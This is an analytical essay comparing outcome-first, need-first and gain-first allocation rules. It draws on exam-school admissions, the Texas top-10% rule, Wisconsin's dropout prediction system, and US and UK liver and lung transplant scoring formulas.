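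The exam schools did badly in the comparison partly because some rejected applicants had such good alternatives. About a quarter of those whose place depended on an offer would otherwise have attended charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. More than half of that quarter would have gone to the Noble Network, a group of strict charter schools that raise test scores sharply. Both explanations can hold, since low rank could hurt a pupil's grades and college applications while losing a place at Noble hurts test scores.

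A child's gain from a selective school is the difference between that school and the child's next-best one, so an authority allocating places by gain would have to know the applicants' alternatives as well as the applicants. Those alternatives differ widely in Chicago, where Barrow and colleagues found that 44% of high-achieving pupils from poor neighbourhoods attended high schools in the bottom fifth nationally for growth in test scores, compared with 21% of those from rich neighbourhoods. Despite this gap, the cutoff results do not show larger gains for the poorer group, perhaps because the families who apply to selective schools are also good at finding other options.

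### Texas: the student who gets the place and the student who loses it

Offering a place to one student means refusing it to another, so choosing between them by benefit requires estimating how much each would gain. A change in Texas admissions made it possible to estimate both. From 1998, Texas guaranteed students in the top tenth of their high-school class admission to any public university in the state, including the most selective, the University of Texas at Austin. Strong students at schools that had rarely sent anybody to Austin gained access, while students outside the top tenth at schools that had sent many tended to lose it.

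In *Winners and Losers?*, Black, Denning and Rothstein (2020) compared the change in each group's results with the change among students whose chances had barely changed. Texas had not collected class ranks before the rule, so they trained a model on later students to estimate who would have been in the top tenth of their class.

| | Students who gained access | Students who lost access |
|---|---|---|
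| Average percentile on state tests | 85 to 89 | 75 to 80 |
| Change in share enrolling at Austin | +5.3 points | −3.7 points |
| Change in share earning a degree from any public university in Texas within six years | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |
| Estimated Austin graduation rate of those whose enrolment changed | 74% | 57% |

The newcomers gained, and the displaced students apparently lost very little, because those students went to other public colleges and graduated at the same rate as before. By this measure, the rule gave places to people who would gain more from them. The effect on earnings is less certain. On one measure, the newcomers earned about 5.5% more nine to eleven years after leaving school, but that gain had disappeared by thirteen to fifteen years, and other measures showed no clear gain.

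The last row of the table suggests that the old system did not always pick the best finishers. The newcomers had higher test scores than the students they displaced, and those who went to Austin were more likely to graduate. For the places that changed hands, then, the new rule did better by both the outcome-first and gain-first standards. This may be partly because strong students at neglected schools had not been applying.

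There are two reasons for caution. The estimate for the displaced students has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so the rule could have led to one fewer degree among them for roughly every three places they lost at Austin. And many of the newcomers might not have attended a public four-year college in Texas without the rule, so some of their gain may come from going to college at all, or from hearing a clear promise of admission, rather than from Austin's selectivity. The Hechinger Report's *Texas top 10 policy didn't expand number of high schools* also describes a later analysis of 20 years of data, which found that the rule did little for schools without a tradition of sending students to the top universities.

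### Merit, incentives and excellence

Many people would defend admitting the children expected to finish highest by appealing to desert rather than to how much those children would gain from the school. A child who has worked for years for a high score seems to have earned the place. This argument is stronger for effort than for talent, but an entrance test cannot show how much of a score is due to effort, talent or a good primary school.

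The argument from incentives is better. If a school gave its places to the children who were furthest behind, or to those with the most room to improve, families would have some reason to let a child's marks slip. When places go to those expected to finish highest, every applicant has a reason to study, including the thousands who will not get in. Comparing children just above and just below the cutoff cannot detect this benefit, because both groups have prepared for the test. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues accept that preparing for the exam may be worthwhile in itself, so their near-zero results do not rule out a gain from having exam schools.

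Competition also has drawbacks. Lisa Barrow told the American Economic Association that getting into Chicago's schools involves "an inordinate amount of stress and test prep". Some families there have given false addresses. In Texas, Black and colleagues cite an estimate that 211 students in each year group moved from a more competitive high school to one where they were more likely to finish in the top tenth. That number is small for such a large state, but it shows that a rule can encourage students to put effort into things other than schoolwork.

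Another defence is that everyone benefits from excellent scientists, surgeons and engineers, so a society should develop its ablest children even if they are already the best off. The Manhattan Institute's *Selective Success* argues that debates about school choice too often sideline the needs of gifted pupils. The wider benefit is a good reason to care about high final levels of achievement, but it supports giving a gifted child the place only if the place makes her a better surgeon or makes her more likely to become one. If she would have been just as good after attending her local school, her future patients gain nothing from her admission. The argument from excellence therefore depends on gains, to other people as well as to the pupil.

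### When the ablest gain most

Outcome-first and gain-first lead to the same choice if able pupils gain more from advanced teaching than others do. Economists call this *complementarity*. Suppose three pupils would reach 50, 70 and 85 points at an ordinary school, and a selective school would add 2, 6 and 12 points. They would finish at 52, 76 and 97, so the third pupil would have both the highest final level and the largest gain.

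An advanced physics class is no use to a child who cannot follow it, so some complementarity must exist across the full range of ability. But there is little evidence that it exists among the strong pupils who apply to selective schools. In Boston, the top quarter gained no more than other applicants near the cutoff. In Chicago, Angrist and colleagues found some signs that pupils who started above their school's median did slightly better than those below it, but the difference was too small to make the effect of an exam school positive.

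Results from abroad are more encouraging, though they measure average gains and not whether the ablest pupils gain most. Romania assigns all pupils to high schools by earlier test scores, and research summarised by Barrow and colleagues found that attending a higher-achieving school there raised scores on an important exam by 0.05 of a standard deviation. A similar system in Trinidad and Tobago raised the number of exams pupils passed. In Britain, where only some schools select, researchers found little or no effect on test scores.

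The best case for separate teaching comes from classes inside ordinary American schools. David Card and Laura Giuliano (2016), in *Can Tracking Raise the Test Scores of High-Ability Minority Students?*, studied a large district where any school with at least one gifted fourth-grader had to set up a separate class. Most seats went to children who had not qualified as gifted but had scored highest in the previous year's tests. Black and Hispanic children who got in this way gained about half a standard deviation in reading and maths, and kept those gains until at least sixth grade. Other pupils were no worse off. Advanced teaching can therefore help high achievers a great deal, but the children who benefited had missed the gifted standard, and the gains were concentrated among groups that selective schools tend to admit in small numbers.

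### Credit for what pupils bring

People often judge a school by how its pupils finish. In the Boston suburb of Newton, 92% of high-school students were proficient in maths, against 78% in neighbouring Waltham. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report that three-bedroom houses on the Newton side of the boundary cost $412,000 on average, while similar ones across the street cost $316,000. Some of that premium may be for safety or pleasant classmates. But a parent who pays it for better teaching could be making the same mistake as someone who credits the school with the 30-point gap in the earlier example. Schools judged by their results, like housing programmes judged by their return rates, have an incentive to choose people who would do well anyway.

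The other common objection is that outcome-first selection adds to children's existing advantages. Entrance scores partly reflect earlier schooling and paid test preparation. In Chicago, 66% of high-achieving pupils from rich neighbourhoods had attended elementary schools with the top rating, while those from poor neighbourhoods were spread about evenly across good and bad schools.

The first objection, where it holds, weakens the second. If exam schools add almost nothing to what pupils learn, then admission adds little to an advantaged child's lead, and exclusion does poorer children little harm, at least in test scores. The second objection is strongest where a place makes a real difference, as it does for safety and may do for college graduation among the Texas newcomers. An institution that has evidence of such gains but still ranks applicants by predicted attainment alone needs to justify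 this with more than its pupils' good results.

### Wisconsin's search for pupils likely to fail

Schools also use predictions to give priority to the pupils at greatest risk. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list of pupils marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). The state advised schools to attend to the pupils marked red first. This is a need-first rule, with each pupil's baseline level predicted from more than 40 facts about the pupil and the school.

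*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of records. The system sorted pupils well, with about 97% of the green group graduating on time, compared with 83% of the yellow group and just under 70% of the red group. But the green group was so much larger that, on these figures, it included roughly a third of the pupils who failed to graduate on time.

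The scores also differed by race among pupils who were equally likely to graduate. For pupils whose actual chance was 80%, the predicted chance was about 35% if they were white and about 60% if they were not. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have helped these white pupils before the non-white pupils.

To test whether the labels helped, the researchers used the same kind of comparison as the exam-school studies. The system assigned colours by comparing each pupil's score, with a small allowance for error, to a threshold of 0.785. Pupils just on the red side of the threshold were very similar to those just on the yellow side, but schools had more reason to help the pupils labelled red. The red label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval running from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12, so the system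 may have helped a good deal or not at all. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that schools had no set instructions for what to do about a pupil labelled red, and nobody systematically recorded what they did.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have done as well without scoring individual pupils. Its districts are so segregated by income and race that facts about a pupil's school and district predict dropout almost as accurately on their own as when combined with the pupil's marks and absences. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Sending extra help to the schools with the worst prospects would be cheaper and easier to explain, and they calculate that it would raise graduation rates by at least as much.

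The calculation assumes that help works equally well for every pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If so, it hardly matters which of those pupils a programme reaches, and the extra accuracy of individual scores brings very little benefit. But if tutoring does much more for a pupil with a 60% chance of graduating than for one with a 30% chance, choosing the right individuals could matter a lot. The dropout score would then be the wrong way to choose them, because it would give priority to the pupil with the 30% chance.

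## Liver transplants: the sickest first or the most life gained

The United States and the United Kingdom both use a formula to decide which patient gets the next liver from a dead donor. The American formula estimates how soon each patient would die without a transplant. The British formula estimates how long each patient would live with the liver on offer and subtracts how long they would live without a transplant. So the American system puts need first and the British one, in principle, puts gain first. In practice the two are much closer, mainly because the British formula looks only five years ahead.

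### MELD

Since 2002 the United States has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease). The original version uses three blood tests: bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver clears; INR, which is higher when blood clots slowly; and creatinine, which builds up when the kidneys fail. *Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* gives the formula as

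MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

where ln is the natural logarithm. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores 22. If her creatinine doubles she goes up to 29, whereas doubling her bilirubin would add less than three points. Scores run from 6 to 40, and patients with higher scores are more likely to die within three months.

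The current version, MELD 3.0, came into use in 2023 and adds sodium, albumin (a protein the liver makes) and sex. Women usually have less muscle than men and so produce less creatinine, so a woman with failing kidneys could score lower than a man in the same condition. MELD 3.0 gives women 1.33 extra points, but that may not be enough. ConsultantLive, a medical news site, cites a November 2025 conference paper by Tanaka, Shane and Lai, which concluded that the new score had not produced a lasting end to the gap between the sexes. A specialist interviewed by the site added that age and height still affect who gets a liver.

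MELD doesn't measure how long a patient would live after the operation, or how miserable the wait is. It also works badly for early liver cancer, because a patient's blood tests can look fairly normal while a tumour grows too large for a transplant to help. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American system, allows exceptions for such cases. OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* explains that a hospital can request a different score when it thinks MELD doesn't reflect a patient's urgency, and a national board decides. Many of these exception scores depend on the median MELD score of recent recipients at transplant, which OPTN's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) revised for every donor hospital.

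A ranking by medical urgency therefore involves a fair amount of committee judgement. In September 2025, a subcommittee proposed an initial score of 40, the maximum, for people who need several abdominal organs at once. The proposal was meant as a stopgap until livers move to "continuous distribution", the kind of combined score already used for lungs (OPTN, 2025).

### Where the sickest gain most

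Over most of its range, the MELD score also ranks patients roughly by how much they would gain from a transplant. *The Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* (Merion, Schaubel and colleagues, 2005) compared Americans who had received a liver with people still waiting at the same score. Recipients' risk of death was 38% lower at scores of 18 to 20 and 96% lower at a score of 40. Below 15 the result reversed, and recipients with scores of 12 to 14 were more than twice as likely to die in the first year after surgery as similar patients who kept waiting.

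The explanation is that survival without a transplant varies enormously between patients, while survival with one varies much less, so most of the difference in gain comes from the baseline. (The result for low scores needs some care. Surgery carries its risk at the start and brings its benefit later, so a patient who loses on average over one year may still gain over ten.)

*Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which uses American registry data, found that patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common kind of liver cancer, lived longer if they got a transplant. But patients without it, whose livers were failing, were likely to gain more from the same organs. Exception points, which give patients with this cancer higher priority on the waiting list, can therefore direct a liver away from the person who would gain most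 from it.

Some patients are also too ill to gain much. *Predicting the survival benefit of liver transplantation in HBV-related acute-on-chronic liver failure* followed 4,577 hospital patients in China whose long-standing liver disease, caused by hepatitis B, had suddenly become much worse. Among matched patients, 77% of those who received a liver were alive a year later, compared with 28% of those who did not. Patients scoring 7 to 10 on a severity scale made for this condition gained more than others, which suggests that a middle group benefits most, as in battlefield triage. Transplant services try to keep people who could not survive the operation off the list. In Britain, according to the British Liver Trust, the assessment checks that a person could recover from surgery and that a transplant would improve their chance of living five years. Once doctors have excluded people who would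 gain little, sickest-first is a much better rule than it would be for everyone with a failing liver.

### How the British score works

British hospitals used to take turns receiving livers, and a hospital's doctors usually gave the organ to the sickest suitable patient. They measured sickness with UKELD, a British score similar to MELD. On 20 March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this system for livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to a local centre, whose doctors choose the recipient.

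NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of the public body that runs the scheme, sets the order in which patients are offered a liver. Patients with sudden liver failure come first, followed by several smaller groups, including some children and people who need more than one organ. If none of them can use the liver, a computer randomly chooses between two remaining groups. There is a 10% chance that it chooses patients with "variant syndromes", whose problem is something other than ordinary liver failure or cancer, and the one who has waited longest gets the offer. There is a 90% chance that it chooses the group containing everyone else, where offers are based on the Transplant Benefit Score.

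The computer calculates that score for each patient whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's. One statistical model predicts the patient's survival on the waiting list without a transplant, using blood results, age, type of disease and similar facts. Another predicts survival after a transplant with this particular liver, so it also uses facts about the donor, such as age and cause of death. The score is the second prediction minus the first. It uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. Because the score depends partly on the donor, the order of patients can change from one liver to the next.

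The hospital of the top-ranked patient has 45 minutes to accept. Hospitals turn down many livers, often because a surgeon thinks a better one will come. Over the scheme's first seven and a half years, the median number of named offers per donor liver was two, and one patient received 34 offers, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. When hospitals had declined a liver at every stage, centres could bid for it on a fast track, which led to 777 transplants, compared with 2,389 from named offers to patients with chronic disease or cancer.

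### What a five-year horizon hides

Both predictions stop at five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation given to hospitals before the launch, defines the score as the area between two survival curves over five years. The area under each curve is the average time that such patients would live during those five years. Anyone still alive at the end is counted as living five years, whether they die the following week or 40 years later.

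The score is the difference between the areas under a patient's survival curves with and without a transplant, though people often describe it more loosely as the difference in the patient's chance of being alive in five years. That measure would be worse because it would not distinguish a patient who will die next month from one who will die in four years. Neither has any chance of reaching five years, but the area under the curve is larger for the second patient.

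Suppose that a liver would suit either of two patients. Pete is 64 and very ill, and without a transplant he would live 0.8 years on average. Olga is 28 and her disease is moving more slowly. Without a transplant, she would live 2.4 of the next five years on average and have a 20% chance of surviving all five. With the liver, either patient would live 4.5 of the next five years on average and have an 85% chance of surviving all five. If they survived those five years with the liver, Pete would live another 10 years on average and Olga another 30. If Olga survived them without a transplant, she would live another three on average.

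| How far ahead the score looks | Pete's gain (years) | Olga's gain (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 years | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 20 years | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| The rest of their lives | 12.2 | 27.0 |

(The two middle rows assume steady death rates after the fifth year.)

Pete scores about 1,350 days under the British system and Olga about 770, so he gets the liver, although she would gain more than twice as much over a lifetime. Extending the horizon to ten years would not change the order, because most recipients of either age are still alive in years six to ten. With these figures, Olga comes first only when the horizon reaches about 16 years. Reliable data over that period must come from patients who had their operations well over a decade ago, when treatment was different.

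The five-year limit also makes predicted survival after a transplant nearly the same for everyone. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the second model gives most groups about 4.5 years. As with a complete cure, ranking by gain is then almost the same as ranking by need. Narayanan and his colleagues, who criticize using predictions to make decisions about people, conclude that the algorithm mostly assesses how long patients would live without a transplant.

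Treating Pete first is still defensible because Olga has time to wait for another liver. Suppose she has a 70% chance of getting one in time and Pete has none. If passed over now, she would lose an average of about eight years (30% of 27), while he would lose 12. Pete should come first whenever her chance of a later liver is better than about 55%. But when new patients like Pete keep joining the list with scores that put them ahead of her, her chance may be much lower than it looks on any one day.

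### Need and benefit in the simulations

Before choosing the score, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians compared several rules. They built models from data on patients who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, then simulated what would have happened under each rule to 1,287 patients and 629 donated livers in 2013. The launch presentation gives the results.

| Rule | Died on the list or became too ill | Total years lived by patients |
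|---|---|---|
| Old scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need: shortest predicted survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility: longest predicted survival with one | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit: largest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

"Utility" here means the rule that puts outcomes first. As many people died under it as under the old scheme, because it favoured patients who were well enough to wait.

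In the simulation, ranking patients by need and ranking them by benefit gave almost the same results. Both led to the same number of deaths, and ranking by benefit added 75 years of life in total, or about three weeks per patient. Ranking by predicted need alone achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over the old scheme. The need rule gave the liver to the sickest patient only if that patient's chance of surviving five years afterwards was above 50%. The totals average roughly four years per patient, so they almost certainly also stop at five years. The simulation therefore could not have shown whether younger patients lost decades of life under the benefit score.

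The comparison with the old scheme is also somewhat suspect. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the simulations ran on patients whose data had not been used to build the models, and that the statisticians compared the results with registry records. This is a sensible way to test a model, but a simulation may leave out things that go wrong in real hospitals. The comparison between need and benefit avoids this problem because both sides are simulated.

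### Younger patients

A patient group had warned in 2015 that the five-year limit underestimated what younger patients would gain, and that the model did not account for how many more years a young person loses by dying. Narayanan and colleagues quote the developers as saying they kept the limit because five years of follow-up data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not.

The effect was large. Researchers calculated scores for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease who had been assessed at Scotland's transplant unit since 2002, filling in other details with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had the same median severity, 56 on UKELD and 16 on MELD.

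| Median prediction | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Survival with one, out of about 1,826 days | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the first row. An older patient could score high enough to expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum severity for joining the list, whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the algorithm "prioritises older patients". The American score and the one used by Eurotransplant, which covers several European countries, did not favour either group.

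This could reflect liver disease itself, since an older person may well die sooner than a younger one with identical blood results. If so, the model is right about who needs a liver most urgently. Death rates also became more equal across age groups after the scheme began, which is hard to attribute merely to bias against the young. But the patients who would best show how long a very sick person survives without a transplant often receive one, so their deaths on the list are never observed. Their survival has to be estimated from other patients, and the model's estimate for each age could therefore be well off.

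Young patients' waiting times worsened sharply relative to those of older patients. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than those over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* put the later gap at 156 days. On these figures, it was the gap that roughly quadrupled. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system is saving lives.

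That reply is true, but it doesn't answer people who care about more than minimising deaths on the list. They may think that a transplant at 28 does more good than one at 64, or that someone who dies at 28 is worse off over her whole life than someone who dies at 64. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Scottish figures suggest that he overstated this, since some very sick younger patients could reach the necessary score. But Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old interviewed by the newspaper, found that her doctors could not override the score and that she had nowhere to appeal.

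### Patients with cancer

The score also produced an unintended result. It uses separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, built from different groups of people. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to the consequences in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. As Narayanan and colleagues describe the problem, adding cancer to a patient's record while keeping everything else the same raised the predicted survival without a transplant.

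Each model may have been reasonable for its own group. Patients who joined the list because of a tumour often had livers that still worked fairly well, so they tended to live longer than patients whose livers were failing. The mistake was to compare numbers from the two models, as though cancer had been protective. For roughly the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) records the concern of the scheme's monitors at the time about how few offers these patients were getting.

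Giving some cancer patients low priority was not necessarily wrong. A reader's comment under the article by Narayanan and colleagues cites a reply in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues, who argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The American finding that patients without cancer gain more from a transplant also supports giving cancer patients lower priority. But a score that ranks one patient roughly correctly for a bad reason can't be trusted to rank the next.

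NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in both models on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023 it set the factor for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the non-cancer models, so that it no longer changed the score, even though the statisticians had found it significant. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the correction for cancer patients had worked.

### Results since 2018

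Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplant did not get worse. Patients also lived longer, counting from the day they joined the list. Such a scheme should be judged by survival from that day, because a hospital can improve its results after surgery simply by refusing the sickest people. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* notes that British policy is to judge any national scheme this way.

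The longer record is more mixed. The ninety-month review, which NHS Blood and Transplant completed in October 2025, gives ranges across the yearly groups.

| Outcome | Before the scheme | Since March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Died or became too ill within a year of joining the list | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Died or became too ill within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

The scheme did much better than the old system in its best year and slightly worse in its worst. The simulations had predicted that deaths would roughly halve. Survival one year after a transplant did not differ significantly, either for the livers the scheme allocates (p = 0.53) or for those local doctors still allocate (p = 0.59).

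These figures don't isolate the effect of the score. On the day the score was introduced, the country also moved from local to national sharing of livers, so a very sick patient in one region could now get a liver from another. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need explain most of the early improvement. The pandemic then disrupted transplants for long periods, and NHS Blood and Transplant suspended named offers between March and July 2020. The supply of livers also matters. Of the patients who joined the list in 2023/24, 61% had a transplant within a year, compared with 74% in the best year.

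### Back towards need

In 2025 a committee reviewed the whole scheme. Patient organisations asked it to look at life-years beyond the five-year limit and to include quality of life on the waiting list. They quoted one transplant recipient who had waited more than three years and had been unable to work for much of that time. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly made plans to die if things got worse.

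Counting quality of life in this way would help patients like Olga. If a year on the waiting list counts half as much as a year in good health, her five-year gain rises from 2.1 to 3.3 years, while Pete's rises only from 3.7 to 4.1, because he would spend less time in that condition. The disability objection to quality-adjusted life-years is weaker here because the transplant removes most of what makes these years bad. Quality of life would still be hard to measure fairly. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that often begins in their twenties or thirties, agrees in *NLOS*, its response to the draft review, that no well-tested tools exist for measuring it.

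That draft recommended moving from the benefit score towards one based on need, which would include quality of life and other clinical factors as well as the risk of death. It also recommended that age should no longer count without adjustment, that patients should be able to appeal, and that anyone should be able to calculate a score. According to Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, the review was complete by the end of the year and its implementation passed to Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe is one of the doctors who wrote to *The Lancet* about the cancer problem.

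The British service would then be giving up the first national scheme to allocate organs by predicted benefit. Based on the 2013 simulation, the loss would be small, about three weeks of life per patient. Britain has never used a score that measures benefit over a whole lifetime. Such a score could give very different results, because it would put many more young patients first, and some older patients who now get a liver would die waiting.

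## Lung transplants: one score that adds urgency and survival

Since 2005 the United States has ranked patients for lungs using the same two predictions as the British liver score, survival with a transplant and survival without one, but it combines them differently. Its first score counted survival without a transplant twice. The score that replaced it in March 2023 nominally gives equal weight to urgency and to survival after the operation, but in practice urgency makes little difference for most patients and outweighs nearly everything else for a few.

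### The Lung Allocation Score

The 2005 score, known as the LAS, looked one year ahead. Let W be the number of days in the next 365 that a patient would live on average without a transplant, and P the number of days in the first 365 after receiving one. Then

LAS = 100 × (P − 2W + 730) / 1,095

where the constants only put the result on a scale from 0 to 100. A patient who would live 100 days without a transplant and 330 with one scores 79. Another, who would live 340 days without and 350 with, scores 37.

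P − 2W equals (P − W) − W, the gain minus the baseline. The LAS therefore scored patients primarily on gain, with an extra bonus for need. This bonus probably mattered more than you would expect from the formula, because most recipients survive their first year, so P doesn't vary much.

Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, explain that lungs used to go first to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor. A patient at 248 miles could therefore get them ahead of a sicker one at 252. The new score was meant to remove such boundaries by turning distance, like every other factor, into points.

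### Choosing the weights

The Composite Allocation Score has a maximum of 100 points.

| Part of the score | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival (urgency) | short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Post-transplant survival | long expected survival over the five years after one | 25 |
| Candidate biology | a blood type, height or antibodies that rule out many donors | 15 |
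| Patient access | being under 18 (20 points) or having donated an organ (5 points) | 25 |
| Placement efficiency | being close to the donor | 10 |

OPTN set these weights partly through the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare two considerations at a time and say which matters more and by how much. A calculation then turns their answers into percentages. Slides from Optum Health Education (2022) show that patients, transplant hospitals and the general public had different priorities. These exercises largely settled the weights for biology and patient access, but the committee in charge of lung policy wanted more evidence before fixing the other three.

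Valapour and colleagues simulated two years of American lung allocation under the old rules and six versions of the new ones. They ran each version ten times, and these are the averages.

| Urgency to survival | Weight on efficiency | Deaths while waiting | Recipients who died within two years | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | – | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| 1 to 1 | 10% | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
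| 1 to 1 | 15% | 269 | 23.6% | 283 |
| 1 to 1 | 20% | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| 2 to 1 | 10% | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |
| 2 to 1 | 15% | 236 | 24.1% | 288 |
| 2 to 1 | 20% | 247 | 23.9% | 245 |

Every version of the score cut deaths on the waiting list by more than a third. The committee chose equal weights for urgency and survival, with 10% for efficiency. Doubling the weight on urgency would have prevented another 29 deaths among people waiting, but equal weights gave more transplants to the patients with the longest predicted survival.

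The simulation provides little evidence that this was a good trade. The share of recipients who died within two years was 23.4% under one version and 23.7% under the other, and the results of individual runs overlapped almost completely. Any advantage would have to come between the third and fifth years, but the simulation stopped at two years because longer follow-up data did not exist. The committee therefore accepted a countable number of extra deaths without being able to count the extra years of life it expected in return.

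### Equal weights, unequal influence

A maximum of 25 points says little about how much a consideration affects the ranking. That depends on how much patients' points differ, and so on the formula that turns a prediction into points. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives both formulas. With P now measured over five years, or 1,826 days, the original versions were

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − W/365) − 1) / 24

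survival points = 25 × P / 1,826

Survival points rise at a constant rate of about 0.014 for each extra day of life, while urgency points rise faster as a patient's expected life on the waiting list gets shorter. Losing a day of that expected life adds 0.009 points for someone almost certain to survive the year and 0.23, or 25 times as much, for someone who would otherwise die almost at once.

If a day of expected survival counted the same in both formulas, adding urgency to survival would rank patients by how many days they gain from a transplant, because short survival without one and long survival with one would be rewarded equally. The curve prevents this by making a day on the waiting list count for less than a day after the transplant until the patient's expected survival on the list falls below about 320 of the next 365 days, and for much more once the patient is very ill.

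Most people on the list are at the flat end of the curve. OPTN's *Summary of CAS subscores used for allocation in active lung registrations* (2025) shows how the points were spread across 999 active registrations that November.

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency points | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 1.37 | 17.26 |
| Survival points | 18.57 | 19.39 | 20.10 | 20.73 | 21.58 |

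Patients' places on the list depend on the differences between their scores. If everyone has at least 18 survival points, those 18 points change nobody's place. Across the middle half of the list, survival points vary by about 1.5 and urgency points by about 0.5, so survival has roughly three times the influence of urgency, not the 57 times found by comparing medians. At the top of the list, urgency has far more influence.

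Three hypothetical patients differ only in these two predictions. Quinn is at the 75th percentile for urgency but the 25th for predicted survival after a transplant. Rosa is at the 25th percentile for urgency and the 75th for survival. Sol has the same predicted survival as Quinn but is at the 99th percentile for urgency.

| | Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | Expected days alive in the five years after one | Urgency points | Survival points | Total |
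|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 310 | 1,356 | 0.65 | 18.57 | 19.22 |
| Rosa | 352 | 1,468 | 0.13 | 20.10 | 20.23 |
| Sol | 40 | 1,356 | 17.26 | 18.57 | 35.83 |

Of the two ordinary patients, Rosa ranks first by one point, although Quinn is worse off without a transplant. The old score would almost certainly have ranked Quinn first because it counted her 42-day disadvantage twice. Rosa would have had to live 84 days longer than Quinn in the first year after surgery to make up the difference.

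Sol ranks far ahead of both. He would still rank above Rosa if a transplant gave him only seven months of life over the next five years and gave her four years. A hospital would be unlikely to put such a patient on the list, but nothing in the score rules it out. So the formula works almost like an outcome-first rule for patients like Quinn and Rosa, and almost like a need-first rule when someone like Sol is waiting.

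Blood type also affects rankings more than its weight suggests. For ordinary adults competing for the same lungs, a 5-point item like this one can easily outweigh both of the 25-point items. A patient with type O gets all 5 points, while a patient with type A gets 0.3. If Quinn were type O, Rosa type A and the donor type O, Quinn would come first by almost four points. There is a good reason for the difference, since Rosa could also use lungs from a type A donor and Quinn could not.

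Someone who says in a preference exercise that urgency and survival matter equally has not said how many points a month of expected life should be worth, or whether the first lost month should count as much as the last. The exercises therefore left those questions to the committee, which had to answer them when it chose the curves. Most of the people it consulted probably never thought about the curves.

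### Results since 2023

In *Early outcomes of lung transplantation under the composite allocation score system*, Cho, White and colleagues (2025) compared outcomes before and after the switch to the composite score among 5,293 adults who joined the waiting list between May 2022 and December 2023. After the switch, the death rate on the waiting list was 21% lower (95% confidence interval 8% to 31%) and the transplant rate was 22% higher. Nine months after surgery, 91.7% of recipients were alive, compared with 90.9% under the old score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

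Some of the fall in deaths presumably came from a larger supply of lungs rather than from the new score. The transplant rate rose even though more people joined the list in the second period than in the first, which suggests that more lungs were available. A ranking decides who gets lungs but does little to increase their number, and in the simulations the new score slightly lowered the transplant rate. The 21% reduction is also about half of what the simulation had predicted, though the two measures are not identical.

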